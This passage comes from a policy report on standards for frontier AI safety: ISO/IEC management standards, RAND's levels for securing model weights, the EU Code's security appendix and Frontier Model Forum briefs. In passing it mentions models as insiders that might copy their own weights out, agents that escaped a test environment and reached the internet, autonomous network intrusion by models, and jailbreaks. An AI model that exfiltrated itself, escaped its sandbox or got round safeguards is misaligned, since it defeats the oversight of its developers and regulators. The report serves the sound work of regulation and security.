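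The failure probabilities also describe random hardware faults. For mistakes in design and software, IEC 61508 mainly prescribes development and testing methods, which are stricter at higher safety integrity levels (SILs), because nobody can calculate the rate of such mistakes from a list of parts. A jailbreak resembles a design mistake more than a random hardware fault, because once somebody publishes one that works, the filter may fail every time anyone tries it. A SIL for a biological filter would therefore be misleading, though a frontier standard could also require stricter methods for more dangerous models.

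ISO 45001, the workplace safety counterpart of ISO/IEC 42001, has the same clause structure. HSE advises that ISO 45001 may help an organisation show that it complies with the law, but that the law does not require it and that its requirements go beyond the law in some respects. HSE does not treat the certificate as proof of compliance, and an inspector who finds an unguarded machine can act whether or not the factory has one. On the same reasoning, a regulator could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as supporting evidence about a developer's organisation but would still have to examine the filter.

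### Why technical standards for frontier AI are scarce

A technical standard needs a quantity that people can measure and agree on. Safety-critical industries normally use the likelihood and severity of harm. Frontier developers mostly use capability thresholds, which are levels of model performance that trigger safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues object that these thresholds stand in for risk without measuring it. The same model could be more or less dangerous depending on who tries to misuse it and what else they have access to.

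Many developers also judge a new model by its marginal risk, but they measure it against different baselines: what people can do without AI, the developer's own previous model, or competitors' models. If a developer allows each new model to add 10 per cent to the risk from the last one, the risk after five models could be 61 per cent higher than at the start, even though every model passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn of this effect. To prevent it, a committee would have to set a fixed baseline before it could write a useful limit.

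Standards committees also work slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and IEC review periods range from three to twelve years, while a frontier model may be out of date within months. In 2026, the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and a recital to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the delayed preparation of standards as one reason.

Models also change after assessment. A plant operator that alters a reactor trip under IEC 61508 must analyse the effect of the change and repeat the affected work. That is manageable for a trip that stays the same for years. A developer that adjusts its model every few weeks, or gives it new tools, would have to either repeat the assessment constantly or rely on an assessment of an older system.

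Technical standards are still possible. A committee could standardise how red teams report their time, skill and access long before anyone agrees how many hours are enough. Such a standard would make results comparable, which is also the purpose of the AI Security Institute's template.

### Gaps between frontier practice and mature standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with established standards, including ISO 31000 on general risk management and ISO 14971 on medical devices. It finds gaps in both the frameworks and the standards.

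| Subject | Established standards | Developers' frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of risk | Defined, though not always in the same way | Mostly left implicit |
| Finding risks | A broad search for sources, events and people affected | Mostly a fixed list of catastrophic risks |
| Limits | Tied to likelihood and severity, with figures in several high-risk industries | Mostly descriptions of capabilities, often without reasons for the choice |
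| Analysis | Several methods together, few of them tried on frontier AI | Mainly model evaluations, with early warning signs that trigger deeper ones |
| Incident reporting | Not explicit in the general standards | Present in some frameworks |
| Testing by outsiders | Rare | Present in some frameworks |

The gap on limits is the most serious for a regulator. In American aviation, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, which Ziosi and colleagues calculate as about once in 114,155 years of continuous flying. A developer, by contrast, might describe a catastrophe that its model must not enable without estimating how likely it is. It is also unclear whether a threshold for cyberattacks and one for biological weapons represent the same level of risk, even when a developer gives them the same label.

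The frameworks date from 2025 or earlier, and developers may analyse more internally than they publish. Still, the comparison suggests that recognising an existing standard would not be enough. A regulator that adopted only the general risk standards would lose the outside testing and incident reports that some developers already promise. The memo recommends that future standards combine the general risk standards with the developers' frameworks, and that developers justify their thresholds and link them to likelihood and severity, but it does not propose any thresholds.

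### Related ISO/IEC documents

ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) adapts ISO 31000 to AI. It is guidance, so it has no requirements for a certifier to audit, but it covers risk in more detail than ISO/IEC 42001. It makes top management accountable and recommends that an organisation consider how it will measure consequences and likelihood, keep the measurements consistent and deal with several risks in combination. These are the right questions for the second developer in the example, but it could answer all of them and still keep its weak safeguard.

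ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) gives guidance on assessing how an AI system affects people and society. IEC 31010 (2019) describes techniques for assessing any kind of risk, and Ziosi and colleagues note that ALARP is among its methods for deciding how much risk to accept. A British regulator could therefore point to an international standard that includes its own test, ALARP, but not to one that applies ALARP to a frontier model.

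Some of these documents have become European standards. The European foreword in BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) required national bodies to adopt the risk guidance by August 2024. ISO/IEC 42001 followed when SIST, the Slovenian standards body, published its version, *Information technology* (2026). Such adoption makes a document a national standard but gives it no special effect under the AI Act.

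### European standards under the AI Act

A standard must be "harmonised" to have legal effect. The European Commission requests it, a European standards organisation writes it, and the Commission reviews it and publishes its reference in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which signing the Code does not give.

The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286, on quality management. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and the Commission published its reference on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks technology policy. It supports Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to have a quality management system. High-risk systems include those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The duties for these systems now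 start in 2027 and 2028.

ISO/IEC 42001 could not fill this role. BSI (2026) explained in webinar slides that existing standards do not match the list of elements in Article 17. For example, neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, provides a strategy for complying with the Act. If the leading international standard did not fit a law about management systems, it is unlikely to fit a future British law about safeguards without additions.

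EN 18286 changes little for frontier safeguards, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that the new standard "changes everything". It is another management standard, and both it and the European Commission's request for standards concern high-risk systems, not general-purpose models. A company that builds a recruitment tool on a frontier model may need EN 18286, but the standard does not cover the model developer's duties. Other standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging are to follow for high-risk systems, while providers of general-purpose models still rely on the Code.

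Harmonised standards also raise a question about independence, because a private committee writes a text that gains legal effect. The European Ombudsman has investigated the standard-setting process for AI and asked the Commission how transparent and inclusive it was. The Commission replied that it reviews each standard before publishing its reference. HSE's recognition of industry guidance has a similar safeguard, but both safeguards are limited by how well officials can judge a technical text.

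### The case for management standards

HSE relies heavily on management systems because a well-designed safeguard will fail if nobody maintains it or if staff can switch it off without telling anyone. Under the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, operators of sites with large quantities of dangerous substances must have a safety management system. Operators of the most hazardous sites must also demonstrate in a safety report that they have put it into effect. HSE's general guidance on managing health and safety uses the same plan-do-check-act cycle as ISO/IEC 42001.

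The incidents of summer 2026 may support this argument. If the AI minister was right that existing best practice would have prevented them, the companies needed to apply that practice, and a management system is meant to ensure that they do. Auditors reviewing internal testing might have asked who was watching the agents and what would happen if they reached the internet.

Management standards also help show who was responsible for a decision. *Edwards* requires the weighing to be done in advance, and a certified developer should have dated records of its criteria, its decisions and who made them. If the second developer's model helped somebody make a weapon, an inquiry could find out who accepted the weak safeguard and why. Without such records, the developer could more easily claim that nobody had foreseen the danger.

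Some companies prefer standards because they are flexible. Alexandru Voica of Synthesia, a London company that makes AI video, told CEPA that it is hard for rigid laws such as the EU's to keep up with the technology. A standard that sets no required level of safety does go out of date more slowly. But at a chemical plant, HSE's inspectors examine the relief valves as well as the management system, and nobody in Britain has the equivalent job for frontier AI.

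A regulator could supply the missing minimum level of protection without rewriting ISO/IEC 42001. Clause 4 requires a company to determine which outside issues affect its AI management system, and ISO/IEC give legal requirements and regulators' decisions as examples. If a British regulator set a minimum level of protection against biological misuse, certified developers would have to take it into account, and an auditor could ask for evidence that they had. The second developer could then no longer rely only on its own criterion.

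## Security levels for model weights

ISO/IEC 42001 sets no minimum level of protection, so the regulator would have to supply one. For theft of model weights, the regulator could take much of that minimum from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by RAND, an American non-profit research organisation. The report sorts attackers into five classes and describes the security a developer would need against each. The drafters of the EU Code and several developers have since used this scheme.

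### Why theft defeats other safeguards

Most safeguards against misuse depend on the developer's control of the computers that run the model. The developer can filter requests and ban suspicious accounts because every user has to go through its servers. A thief with a copy of the weights can bypass those servers. The stolen model may refuse dangerous requests at first, but the thief can retrain it to stop refusing, and the developer cannot recall the copy. Removing dangerous material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that would keep much of its value after a theft.

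Stealing a model is also cheap compared with building one. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a US cent per 750 words, approximately. By 2024, at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked. RAND's examples are a Meta model and a Mistral model.

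Weights are easier to protect than the ideas behind them. They fill terabytes, and few people need to read them in full, whereas an engineer can memorise a model's design. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to this kind of knowledge and finds that it can leak through a conference talk or a casual conversation. A developer that met a standard for weights could therefore still fail to protect its training methods.

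### How RAND built its scheme

RAND drew on interviews with 32 experts and on published sources to list 38 ways to steal weights or help steal them. It included an attack if there was evidence that someone had carried it out, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that were not public. The attacks include exploiting unpatched software, using stolen passwords, tampering by suppliers, bribery and armed break-ins. Some use cheap equipment, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

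The experts then rated how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If an attack scored 1 for criminal gangs but more than 1 for intelligence agencies, RAND generally placed the defence against it at level four. Eight of the 38 attacks were infeasible for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest. RAND adjusted the resulting lists with the experts, so the levels are based on structured judgement, not measured rates of theft.

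The classes of attacker, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce, are unusually concrete.

| Class | Roughly comparable to | Time | Budget | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| 2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
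| 4 | 100 specialists with state support | A year | $10 million | Many foreign intelligence agencies |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

Fourteen of the 32 experts worked at frontier AI companies, and six were government national security staff. Donations to RAND funded the work. The scheme is therefore more independent than a guide written by the industry, though it relies heavily on experts from companies it would be used to assess.

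### What separates levels three, four and five

A developer reaches a level when its security can probably stop the matching class of attacker, although for level five RAND requires only a plausible claim that it can. Levels one and two consist mostly of ordinary good security, such as prompt software updates and multifactor authentication. From level three, the developer must assume that an attacker may already be inside.

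| | Level three | Level four | Level five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Central, on dedicated devices | Isolated, with a hardware limit on how fast data can leave | On a network with no outside connection, except for production use |
| Access | Through software that makes copying harder | Specialised hardware for all external interfaces | Supervision for everyone |
| Staff | An insider-threat programme | A more advanced programme, with occasional integrity tests | Protection for executives and staff who handle sensitive material |
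| Suppliers | Security in line with the developer's own | Source-code audits for hardware | In-house or extremely reliable suppliers only |
| Testing | An elite outside team, which also tests insider threats | Attempts to steal the weights | An active search for undiscovered flaws |
| Existing benchmark | NIST SP 800-171 | FedRAMP High, a US standard for government cloud services | Protection equivalent to that for top-secret US intelligence |
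| Independent layers of defence | 2 | 4 | 8 |

Level four also calls for confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted except inside a protected area of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed on its value, although it was not ready for production use in 2024.

The limit on output is an engineering control that can work even after an intruder gets in. If a model's weights fill 2 terabytes and the hardware limits output to 1 megabyte a second, copying them takes about 23 days. At 100 megabytes a second, it takes less than six hours. One megabyte is roughly 170,000 words of English, so a text service might manage with the lower limit, but a video service might not. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and nearly free, while others thought it ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use.

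They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on a few dozen at most, while others thought cutting access that far was unnecessary or impractical. They broadly agreed on levels one and two and differed somewhat on level three. Opinions on the top two levels ranged from thinking level three would already stop everyone to thinking nothing could seriously hinder the strongest states.

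RAND did not intend the levels as a complete standard or a compliance regime. A regulator that used them that way would have to decide which measures were compulsory and what evidence would show that an unusual design was equally secure.

### The EU Code's version

The EU Code takes its definition of "non-state external threats" almost word for word from RAND's third class of attacker. It covers operations comparable to what about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals could do in several months with up to €1 million, using major attack infrastructure but starting with no access to the target.

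Under Commitment 6 of the Code, each signatory writes a "Security Goal" naming the attackers it means to stop. These must include non-state outsiders, insiders and any others the company expects, given what its models can do now and are likely to be able to do later. This minimum set of attackers is close to the one in RAND's level three. A company must also defend against states if it expects them to attack. The Code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company can compare its security with in its Model Report.

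The Code's security appendix is much more specific than its provisions on filters. A company must keep a secure register of every device and location where it stores unreleased weights, and receive an alert if anyone copies them to a device it does not manage. It must encrypt the weights in transit and, as appropriate, in storage, with at least 256-bit security, and decrypt them only for legitimate use and only into temporary memory. It must authorise each person and program with access, and check those permissions at least every six months. An auditor with the right records could test most of these requirements in an afternoon.

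The measures against insiders include background checks, training and limits on how many people can access the weights without using a hardened interface. RAND's 2024 scheme was mostly about human thieves, but the Code also counts AI models as possible insiders, because a model might copy its own weights out of the company. Developers must therefore also run models in isolated environments.

Some of the appendix's requirements are still weak. It sets no number for "limiting the number of people" and requires confidential computing only "as appropriate". It calls for independent security reviews only if the company's own expertise is inadequate, whereas RAND requires them from level two. A company that considers its own expertise adequate could therefore do less under the Code than RAND expects of a fairly ordinary business.

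Each measure in the appendix has an objective, and a developer may replace the measure with another that achieves the same objective. One objective is to prevent unauthorised access to weights in storage and transit, and its measure includes keeping the encryption keys on a particular kind of security chip. A developer that keeps them in a separate hardware vault instead would have to explain in its Model Report why the vault protects the weights just as well.

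A signatory to the EU Code that departs from a measure has to justify itself to the AI Office against the objective printed beside that measure. The rule for departures from an ACOP is similar, except that a British defendant has to show that it met the underlying legal duty. The EU test is easier to apply because the objective is narrower than the duty. If a British regulator approved the appendix as part of an ACOP, it could keep these objectives as guidance on what counts as an adequate alternative.

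The Code exempts a model that is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download, since a thief would gain little from stealing it. The duty to secure weights also ends once a company publishes them. Even the strictest standard for weight security therefore cannot deal with the risks of open models.

### Certificates and codes for ordinary security

Developers already hold security certificates, but these don't show that a company has reached a particular level of security. The best-known standard, ISO/IEC 27001, works in the same way as ISO/IEC 42001, with its own list of 93 security controls. A company could accept the risk of theft by a foreign intelligence agency and still be certified.

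SOC 2 is an American scheme in which an accounting firm reports on a company's controls against criteria for security and, optionally, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. A Type 2 report gives evidence that staff follow the rules. But the company designs the controls, and SOC 2 doesn't require anyone to test them against an attack by a hundred specialists with state support.

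The UK government's voluntary *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is more relevant. Its 13 principles run from a model's design to its disposal and cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. It requires developers to protect confidential weights in proportion to the risk. The European standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification and later into a European standard, EN 304 223. The code and its ETSI versions set baseline requirements for AI systems in general, including systems such as a retailer's chatbot, and do not describe how to stop a state attacker.

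Of the documents here, a British regulator could most easily recognise these two, because one comes from a government department and the other from a standards body, but they would add the least for a frontier developer.

The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends that developers protect unreleased weights with either the US government's NIST Cybersecurity Framework (or an approximate equivalent, such as SP 800-172) or NIST's baseline for high-impact systems. NIST designed SP 800-172 to protect against advanced, well-funded attackers, but did not design it for clusters of AI chips. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, says that ordinary monitoring tools may not cope with the volume of data in an AI data centre, and that current data-centre standards rarely do enough about signals that leak from equipment,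 except in classified settings.

### What the developers claim

Google DeepMind linked its policy most directly to RAND's levels. Its September 2025 framework recommended security at about level two for models that could give serious help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, level three for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and level four for models that could fully automate it. These are targets for when a model reaches the threshold, not certification of Google's current security.

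Anthropic uses its own scale. In May 2025 it announced that it had put its "ASL-3" security standard into effect. It designed the standard to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. The standard did not cover sophisticated insiders or states that specifically target the company, so it falls slightly short of RAND's level three. xAI claimed in August 2025 that its security was sufficient against a motivated non-state attacker, which also suggests level three.

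OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework does not name a RAND level. In 2026 the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. In response, OpenAI scaled up tests of its safeguards and security controls, but it did not describe a class of attacker that the controls should defeat.

No outside body appears to have published a finding that any of these companies meets a particular RAND level. Their ISO/IEC 27001 certificates and SOC 2 reports do not show whether they meet one. The AI Office may know more, because signatories must send it any available reports from independent security reviews, as far as confidentiality allows.

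In *Security*, a 2025 talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers at AI developers sometimes still kept weights on their own hardware and laptops, though this would probably become rarer. RAND's level two requires weights to stay on servers, so a developer that allowed researchers to keep them on laptops could not have reached level three.

### Specifying the highest level

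In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft from a non-profit task force that wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft concentrates on work that takes years to arrange, such as constructing buildings and ordering specialised chips.

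In this design, development takes place on a network with no connection to the outside world. The network contains "weight enclaves", each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run. A physical limit on outgoing data would stop thieves from removing the weights even if every other defence failed. Larger transfers require encrypted physical media, which may make it impractical to train one model across several sites.

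Thiergart and colleagues built the draft as an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security controls. The overlay lists what a developer must add or change, so an organisation that already uses the catalogue does not have to start again. This makes the draft far more specific than RAND's 2024 outline of level five, but it is still incomplete. It leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material in training data. It also includes no measures specifically against a model that tries to steal itself.

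The draft is weaker on independence. Its contributors include OpenAI's head of information security and several Anthropic staff, which is reasonable for a technical draft. But it also gives the developer's own chief security officer, or a site security manager, the authority to accredit a secure building. A public agency accredits the equivalent government buildings.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) claims that proven technology is now enough to build one kind of level-five facility, which would run finished models for uses such as national security and emergency response. This narrows the dispute but doesn't settle it, because a building that only runs finished models is easier to seal off than one where hundreds of researchers train new ones.

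Official bodies have started to take an interest. NIST's agenda (2026) for a workshop on AI data-centre security lists talks on a RAND standard for level three, the level-five overlay and a framework from CAISI. NIST has also released SP 800-239, a draft analysis of threats and gaps in AI data centres, which the law firm Wiley describes in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). A finished level-three standard would probably be more useful to a British regulator than the level-five draft, because developers could meet it sooner.

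### When the attacker is a model

RAND's attacker classes link an attacker's ability to a number of people, a length of time and a sum of money, but that link is now weaker. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168, so RAND's weakest attacker, with $1,000 to spend, could afford five attempts at that price.

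The test was easier than a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that the models' cyber safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the attacker a head start. A developer at level three should have people watching at all times and at least two independent layers of defence, so the result does not show that an attacker could steal a frontier model's weights for $168.

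However, switching the safeguards off matters less when assessing what could happen after a theft, because a thief would have the model in roughly that condition and could use it to attack the next developer.

Evidence from real attacks is more modest so far. In November the NCSC reported a marked rise in attacks using AI since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). AI made the attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but it gave a typical attacker no new capability, and the weaknesses they exploited were not new. A week later, the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) warned that frontier models had changed the risk calculation for every organisation.

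Cheaper attacks can raise the risk even if each one is no more likely to succeed than before, because attackers can try more often. RAND scores the chance that a single operation succeeds, and notes that repeated attempts raise the total risk. If each independent attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give about an 18 per cent chance of at least one success, and 200 give about 98 per cent.

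The scheme can accommodate this with some changes. RAND defines each class as "comparable to" a team of a certain size, so a lone criminal with a very capable model could count as class three despite spending only a few hundred dollars. The levels would still describe how strong the defence has to be, but the assumption that only a well-funded group can mount a strong digital attack no longer holds. Bribery, break-ins and tampering with hardware still need people, so budgets remain a better guide to an attacker's capability there. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, lead author on RAND's original report, also expects AI to empower attackers with fewer resources.

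A regulator would do better to define the attacker by demonstrated skills and retest the definition against new models, perhaps every six months. The Code's €1 million figure could stay as an illustration.

### Why recognition is closest here

Weight security comes closer to meeting HSE's conditions than any other safeguard examined so far. The hazard is well defined because someone outside the company either has the weights or does not. Two assessors can agree on whether a register exists, whether the encryption is strong enough and who has access. Many of the best measures are physical engineering controls, which HSE prefers to procedures. A hardware limit on output, for example, works even when an employee breaks the rules. Companies also have decades of experience with the underlying controls in banking, defence and cloud computing.

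A British regulator with the necessary powers could start with the EU Code's security appendix, make outside review compulsory, and recognise the result as good practice for protecting model weights from criminals and insiders. Most leading American developers have signed up to the appendix, so they would struggle to argue that its measures are impracticable.

Above that level, the main dispute is over how much developers should sacrifice for security. RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow research or restrict collaboration. A developer might reasonably say that moving all its research onto a sealed network would make it lose a year's lead over competitors. Whether that loss is grossly disproportionate depends on how harmful the theft of that particular model would be. For a model that could automate AI research, even a very large sacrifice might be justified.

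It is also still unclear whether level five is feasible for training, although RAND's new design makes it harder to argue that the level is impossible for a facility that only runs finished models. A regulator could ask developers to start now on the parts that take longest, such as buildings and chips, before deciding whether to require the whole level.

Finally, nobody certifies the upper levels. The NCSC already approves companies to test government networks, and such companies could probably assess level three. Testing level four or five requires knowledge of how intelligence agencies break into systems, and most people with that knowledge work for those agencies. Britain could assign the testing to the NCSC, which is part of GCHQ, but an American developer might hesitate to show a foreign intelligence service exactly how it protects its weights.

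## Frontier Model Forum briefs and technical reports

RAND took advice from people at AI companies but wrote its own report, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's documents come from the companies' association. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It identifies best practices for frontier AI safety, supports research and helps its members share information about threats. The Forum's *Our mission* describes it as a non-profit that does not lobby and is funded by membership fees. It is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the usual legal form for American trade associations.

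HSE lists guidance "agreed by a body" that represents an industry, such as a trade federation, as a possible source of good practice. The Forum is the closest thing frontier AI has to such a body.

### Who runs the Forum and who writes its documents

The Frontier Model Forum is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Each of the six members had one person on the board, and at least four of those six people worked on policy or public affairs. In the Forum's *Our purpose*, the founders had promised an advisory board with a range of backgrounds, but the annual report does not mention one.

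The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* sets out the conditions for joining. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. It must also publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing their risks, have a safety review that could delay a release, and commit to funding the Forum for at least three years.

For its work on biology, the Forum held regular meetings of experts from inside and outside its member companies, and it drew on these meetings for three of its briefs. It invites comments on its technical reports after publication. The Forum does not explain in its annual report who approves a text, but it plans to review comments on its newest document "in consultation with our members", so the companies probably influence the final wording.

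### Risks, thresholds and assessments

The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* lists 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports up to the end of July 2026. The technical reports explain how companies put into practice their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies that set out which capabilities trigger which safeguards.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) identifies three areas of extreme risk on which members are converging: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; advanced cyberattacks; and autonomous behaviour, such as a model that improves itself. Each member's framework covers at least two of these areas. The Forum considers a framework most useful where the model adds to existing risk and there is a credible route to severe and widespread harm that could be sudden or irreversible.

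Members typically use two thresholds in sequence. A model crosses the first when it could enable extreme harm without extra safeguards. The developer then adds safeguards and applies the second threshold, which is whether the remaining risk is low enough to release the model or train it further. For example, a model that could guide a novice through making a nerve agent has crossed the first threshold, and its release depends on how well the safeguards work.

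The Forum gives no figure for either threshold. It notes that developers share no numerical definition of severe harm, though it mentions economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars. It also leaves open whether developers should measure risk against a fixed baseline or against whatever is already on the market. The second method allows the gradual increase in risk that Ziosi and colleagues warned about, which the Forum calls "risk creep". But the Forum worries that a fixed baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards. A regulator could largely remove that objection by holding every developer in its market to the same baseline, which a voluntary association cannot do.

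The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how developers check whether a model has reached the first threshold. One method is to compare it with a model they have already assessed. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology tests, the developer may infer that it poses less biological risk. This saves work, but any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over to the new one.

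The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) gives three purposes for outside assessment: confirming a developer's claims, testing them with different methods, and supplying expertise the developer lacks. The Forum recommends outside assessment only "where appropriate", whereas the EU Code requires independent evaluators in most cases. Five of the Forum's six members signed the Code, so they have accepted a stricter rule in Europe than their own association recommends.

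The Forum's main early document on security is a 2024 brief on foundational practices, which it wrote to explain how companies currently approach security. RAND instead aimed to work out what would stop a given attacker.

### Publications of 2026

The Forum has published more on agents and incidents this year. Its 2026 briefs cover the monitoring of models' written reasoning, incident reporting and response, security practices for AI agents, and agents that use biological tools. Its fifth technical report, *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), acknowledges that cyber thresholds and mitigations are hard to set, even though every member's framework covers cyber risk.

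Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, published in November, is the most promising document for a regulator. It presents a method for rating jailbreaks, which are reproducible techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Assessors score each jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws.

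The Forum plans to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. Most other documents on safeguards have never been tested for specificity in this way. The Forum is taking public comments until 21 December. The ratings are meant to help developers decide which jailbreaks to fix first. A regulator would still have to decide which ratings require a fix, and by when.

### The mitigations report, item by item

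The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) is the document most directly about safeguards. The table classifies the document's main points as requirements, options or descriptions of what developers do. A "requirement" here is only firm advice, because the Forum cannot compel anyone to follow it.

| Subject | The Forum's position | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on filtered training data | Developers should combine it with other safeguards | Requirement |
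| Ways to filter training data | Developers can use keywords or automated classifiers | Option |
| Removing knowledge after training | Researchers are investigating it, with uncertain results | Description |
| Training models to refuse | Developers typically combine several methods | Description |
| Customers who retrain a model | Developers could screen the customers or their data | Option |
| Layers of protection | Developers typically use several | Description |
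| Automated checks on use | Developers can choose among several kinds | Option |
| Response to misuse | Developers typically match it to the severity | Description |
| Human review | People can review flagged material in some cases | Option |
| Identity checks for less restricted versions | Developers might consider them | Option |
| Staged release | Developers may start with a small group | Option |
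| Limits on what a model can reach | Developers restrict its operating environment | Description |
| Sharing threat information | Developers can share it voluntarily | Option |
| Checking that safeguards work | It is "important" for developers to do this | Requirement |
| Test methods | Developers may test safeguards separately and together | Option |
| Testers' access | Many developers give at least what an attacker would have | Description |
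| Estimating the remaining risk | Some developers have begun to explore methods | Description |
| Structured safety arguments | Some developers have begun to write them | Description |

Only two of the 18 points are requirements, and both are loose. Developers should check that safeguards reduce risk to "acceptable levels under realistic conditions", but each developer decides what is acceptable. Combining safeguards is sound advice, but the benefit depends on whether they fail independently. Two filters that each miss 10 per cent of dangerous requests will together miss 1 per cent if their failures are independent, but still 10 per cent if the same requests get past both. The Forum recognises that testing safeguards together can reveal shared weaknesses, but leaves this testing optional.

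The descriptions are also hard to check, because they rarely name the companies. In its report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says it offers a "field-wide perspective", not an account of any one organisation's method. An auditor who reads that "many developers" give testers generous access cannot tell whether a particular member does. Describing a practice also does not show that it works. The Forum wrote in June 2025 that developers restrict what models can do in their operating environment, for example by limiting network access. About a year later, agents from OpenAI, a founding member, escaped their test environment and reached the internet.

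The report is more useful as an explanation of the engineering. Developers can have a second language model check each message, which is easy to set up but uses extra computing power every time. A classifier trained for the task usually needs less computing power and can stop an answer while the model is still writing it. A probe, which looks for warning patterns in the model's internal calculations, needs even less but generally has to be retrained for each new model. These comparisons would help a regulator assess two of HSE's conditions, technical feasibility and sacrifice, although the Forum gives no cost figures.

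The Forum also acknowledges that a few dozen harmful examples can sometimes undo a model's training to refuse. It considers removing dangerous knowledge from a model unreliable for now, so developers depend more on safeguards they add after training. HSE prefers to eliminate hazards, and would want evidence that elimination isn't yet practicable before it recognised a document that relies on other safeguards.

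### Does the Forum's work count as guidance "agreed by a body"?

The Forum could plausibly count as a trade body under HSE's scheme, but it represents only part of its sector. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists safety policies from xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, G42 and Magic, none of which was among the Forum's six members. DeepSeek and Alibaba were not members either. A regulator that recognised a Forum document would apply the practices of six American companies to competitors that had no vote on them.

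It is less clear that the documents are guidance. A company can follow guidance only if it contains recommendations, and most of the mitigations report has none. Forum documents could still help a developer with a later step in an ALARP demonstration, the search for further measures. The mitigations report is a good list to start from, and a developer that had never considered half of the measures in it would need to explain why.

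### Buncefield: industry guidance with the regulator involved

HSE has worked with industry guidance for decades, and the response to the Buncefield explosion shows what a regulator can add to it. In December 2005, a petrol tank at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire overflowed during filling. Its gauge had stuck, and the separate switch that should have stopped the flow did not work. Vapour from the spilled petrol exploded and injured more than 40 people.

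Fuel companies and regulators then worked out new standards together, eventually through the Process Safety Leadership Group, whose members included trade associations, trade unions, HSE and the environmental regulators. HSE published the group's final report in 2009. Its guidance on overfilling applied to petrol tanks above a stated height that fill faster than 100 cubic metres an hour. It called for overfill protection that was independent of the ordinary gauge and met the process industry's version of IEC 61508.

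The industry knew how operators ran their tanks and what they could realistically change. The regulators had the findings of the accident investigation and the power to inspect. Because they had agreed to the guidance, a site manager could expect an inspector to ask about the equipment in it. The guidance also defined its scope precisely enough for the manager to know which tanks it covered.

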